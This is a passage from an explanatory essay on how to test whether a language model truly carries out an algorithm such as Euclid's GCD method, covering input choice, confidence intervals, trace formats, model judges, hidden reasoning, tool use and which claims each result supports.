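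### Does a perfect score show that the steps were right?

In *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 detailed descriptions of 30 textbook algorithms and ten random inputs for each. GPT-4 got every answer right for 26 of the algorithms and every answer wrong for the other four, which needed difficult arithmetic. Checking all the steps by hand would have taken too long, but the researchers argued that when an algorithm is complex and each state depends on the last, a model is very unlikely to get every case right for the wrong reason.

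A perfect score on ten pairs is good evidence against guessing, but much weaker evidence against a different method that usually works. A model using Charton's list has about a 19% chance of getting ten random pairs right (0.847¹⁰). If the pairs' GCDs are spread evenly from 1 to 100, its chance falls to about one in 700 million. The choice of inputs therefore matters more than the perfect score. The number of inputs also matters, since the Wilson interval for ten out of ten runs from 72% to 100%.

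Zheng and colleagues checked the intermediate results for five algorithms, and GPT-4 made no mistakes. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached the right final answer in one of ten breadth-first searches, but it didn't get all the intermediate results right in any of them.

### Choices that affect the result

*Free text or a fixed format.* A fixed format makes traces easy to check, but it may lead the model to use a procedure it wouldn't otherwise use. Free text is closer to ordinary use but harder to parse. For example, Hegde's parser would treat "12 × 4 = 46… no, 48" as a false equation, even though the model corrected itself. A tester can try both formats on the same pairs and see whether accuracy changes.

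The judge of a model's solution can be a program or another language model. A program applies the same rule every time, while a language model can read free text but may accept flawed work. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), model judges passed a solution that left out a necessary rule, apparently filling in the rule themselves. *C2-Faith* (2026) found that when OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly accepted an altered step, its comments tended to describe the step as a natural continuation. It did better on steps with concrete mathematics. On the same 300 solutions in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, a Gemini model flagged 26.4% for using a substitute method, a Claude model 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. Nwadike and colleagues accept model judges where no program can do the job, but treat their verdicts as weaker evidence.

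If a commercial model doesn't show its full reasoning, the tester can ask it to write out the steps of Euclid's algorithm in its answer. But the model may have already found the GCD in its hidden reasoning, in which case editing a visible step won't show how it found it. Turning off the hidden reasoning, where the developer allows it, makes the edit test more informative, though the result may not apply to the model as people normally use it.

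If the model can run code, the tester should examine any code it ran and rerun it to confirm the result. Python has a built-in function for the greatest common divisor, and a model that calls it has used whichever algorithm Python's developers chose. To find out what the model can do itself, the tester has to switch the tools off.

Testing each pair of numbers several times can show whether a model switches methods, since it may use Euclid's algorithm on one attempt and factor both numbers on the next. For estimating accuracy, though, the money for repeated attempts is usually better spent on new pairs. Counting a pair as solved if any attempt succeeds would make the model look more reliable than it is.

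### What each result allows a tester to claim

Nwadike and colleagues sort evidence into levels. Level 0 is right answers alone, level 1 adds traces that nobody has checked, and level 2 adds a measure of their validity. They recommend edit tests as a further addition. For Euclid's algorithm, the claims can be more specific:

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Right answers on a list of pairs | The model computes the GCD on these inputs |
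| Right answers on new pairs with many different GCDs, including pairs that separate the rivals | It computes the GCD on inputs of this kind, about as reliably as the interval indicates, and does not rely on the rival rules tested |
| Valid traces for those pairs | It can write out Euclid's algorithm correctly on inputs of this kind |
| Similar results on longer pairs | The same, up to the longest length tested |
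| Edits that change the answer as predicted | Its answers depend on the steps it writes |
| Right answers and valid traces for changed versions | It can adapt the algorithm as well as repeat it |
| All of these together | It runs this algorithm in its written steps, on inputs of this kind |

Even the last claim covers only the sequence of divisions, and only when the model writes them out. A claim about how the model reaches answers without writing steps would need evidence from its activations.

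A model that runs the algorithm can still make mistakes, so a few failures don't refute the claim, but a consistent pattern of failures can. If the model keeps answering with the difference between the two numbers, the tester can say that it subtracts once and stops, whatever it writes about Euclid's algorithm.
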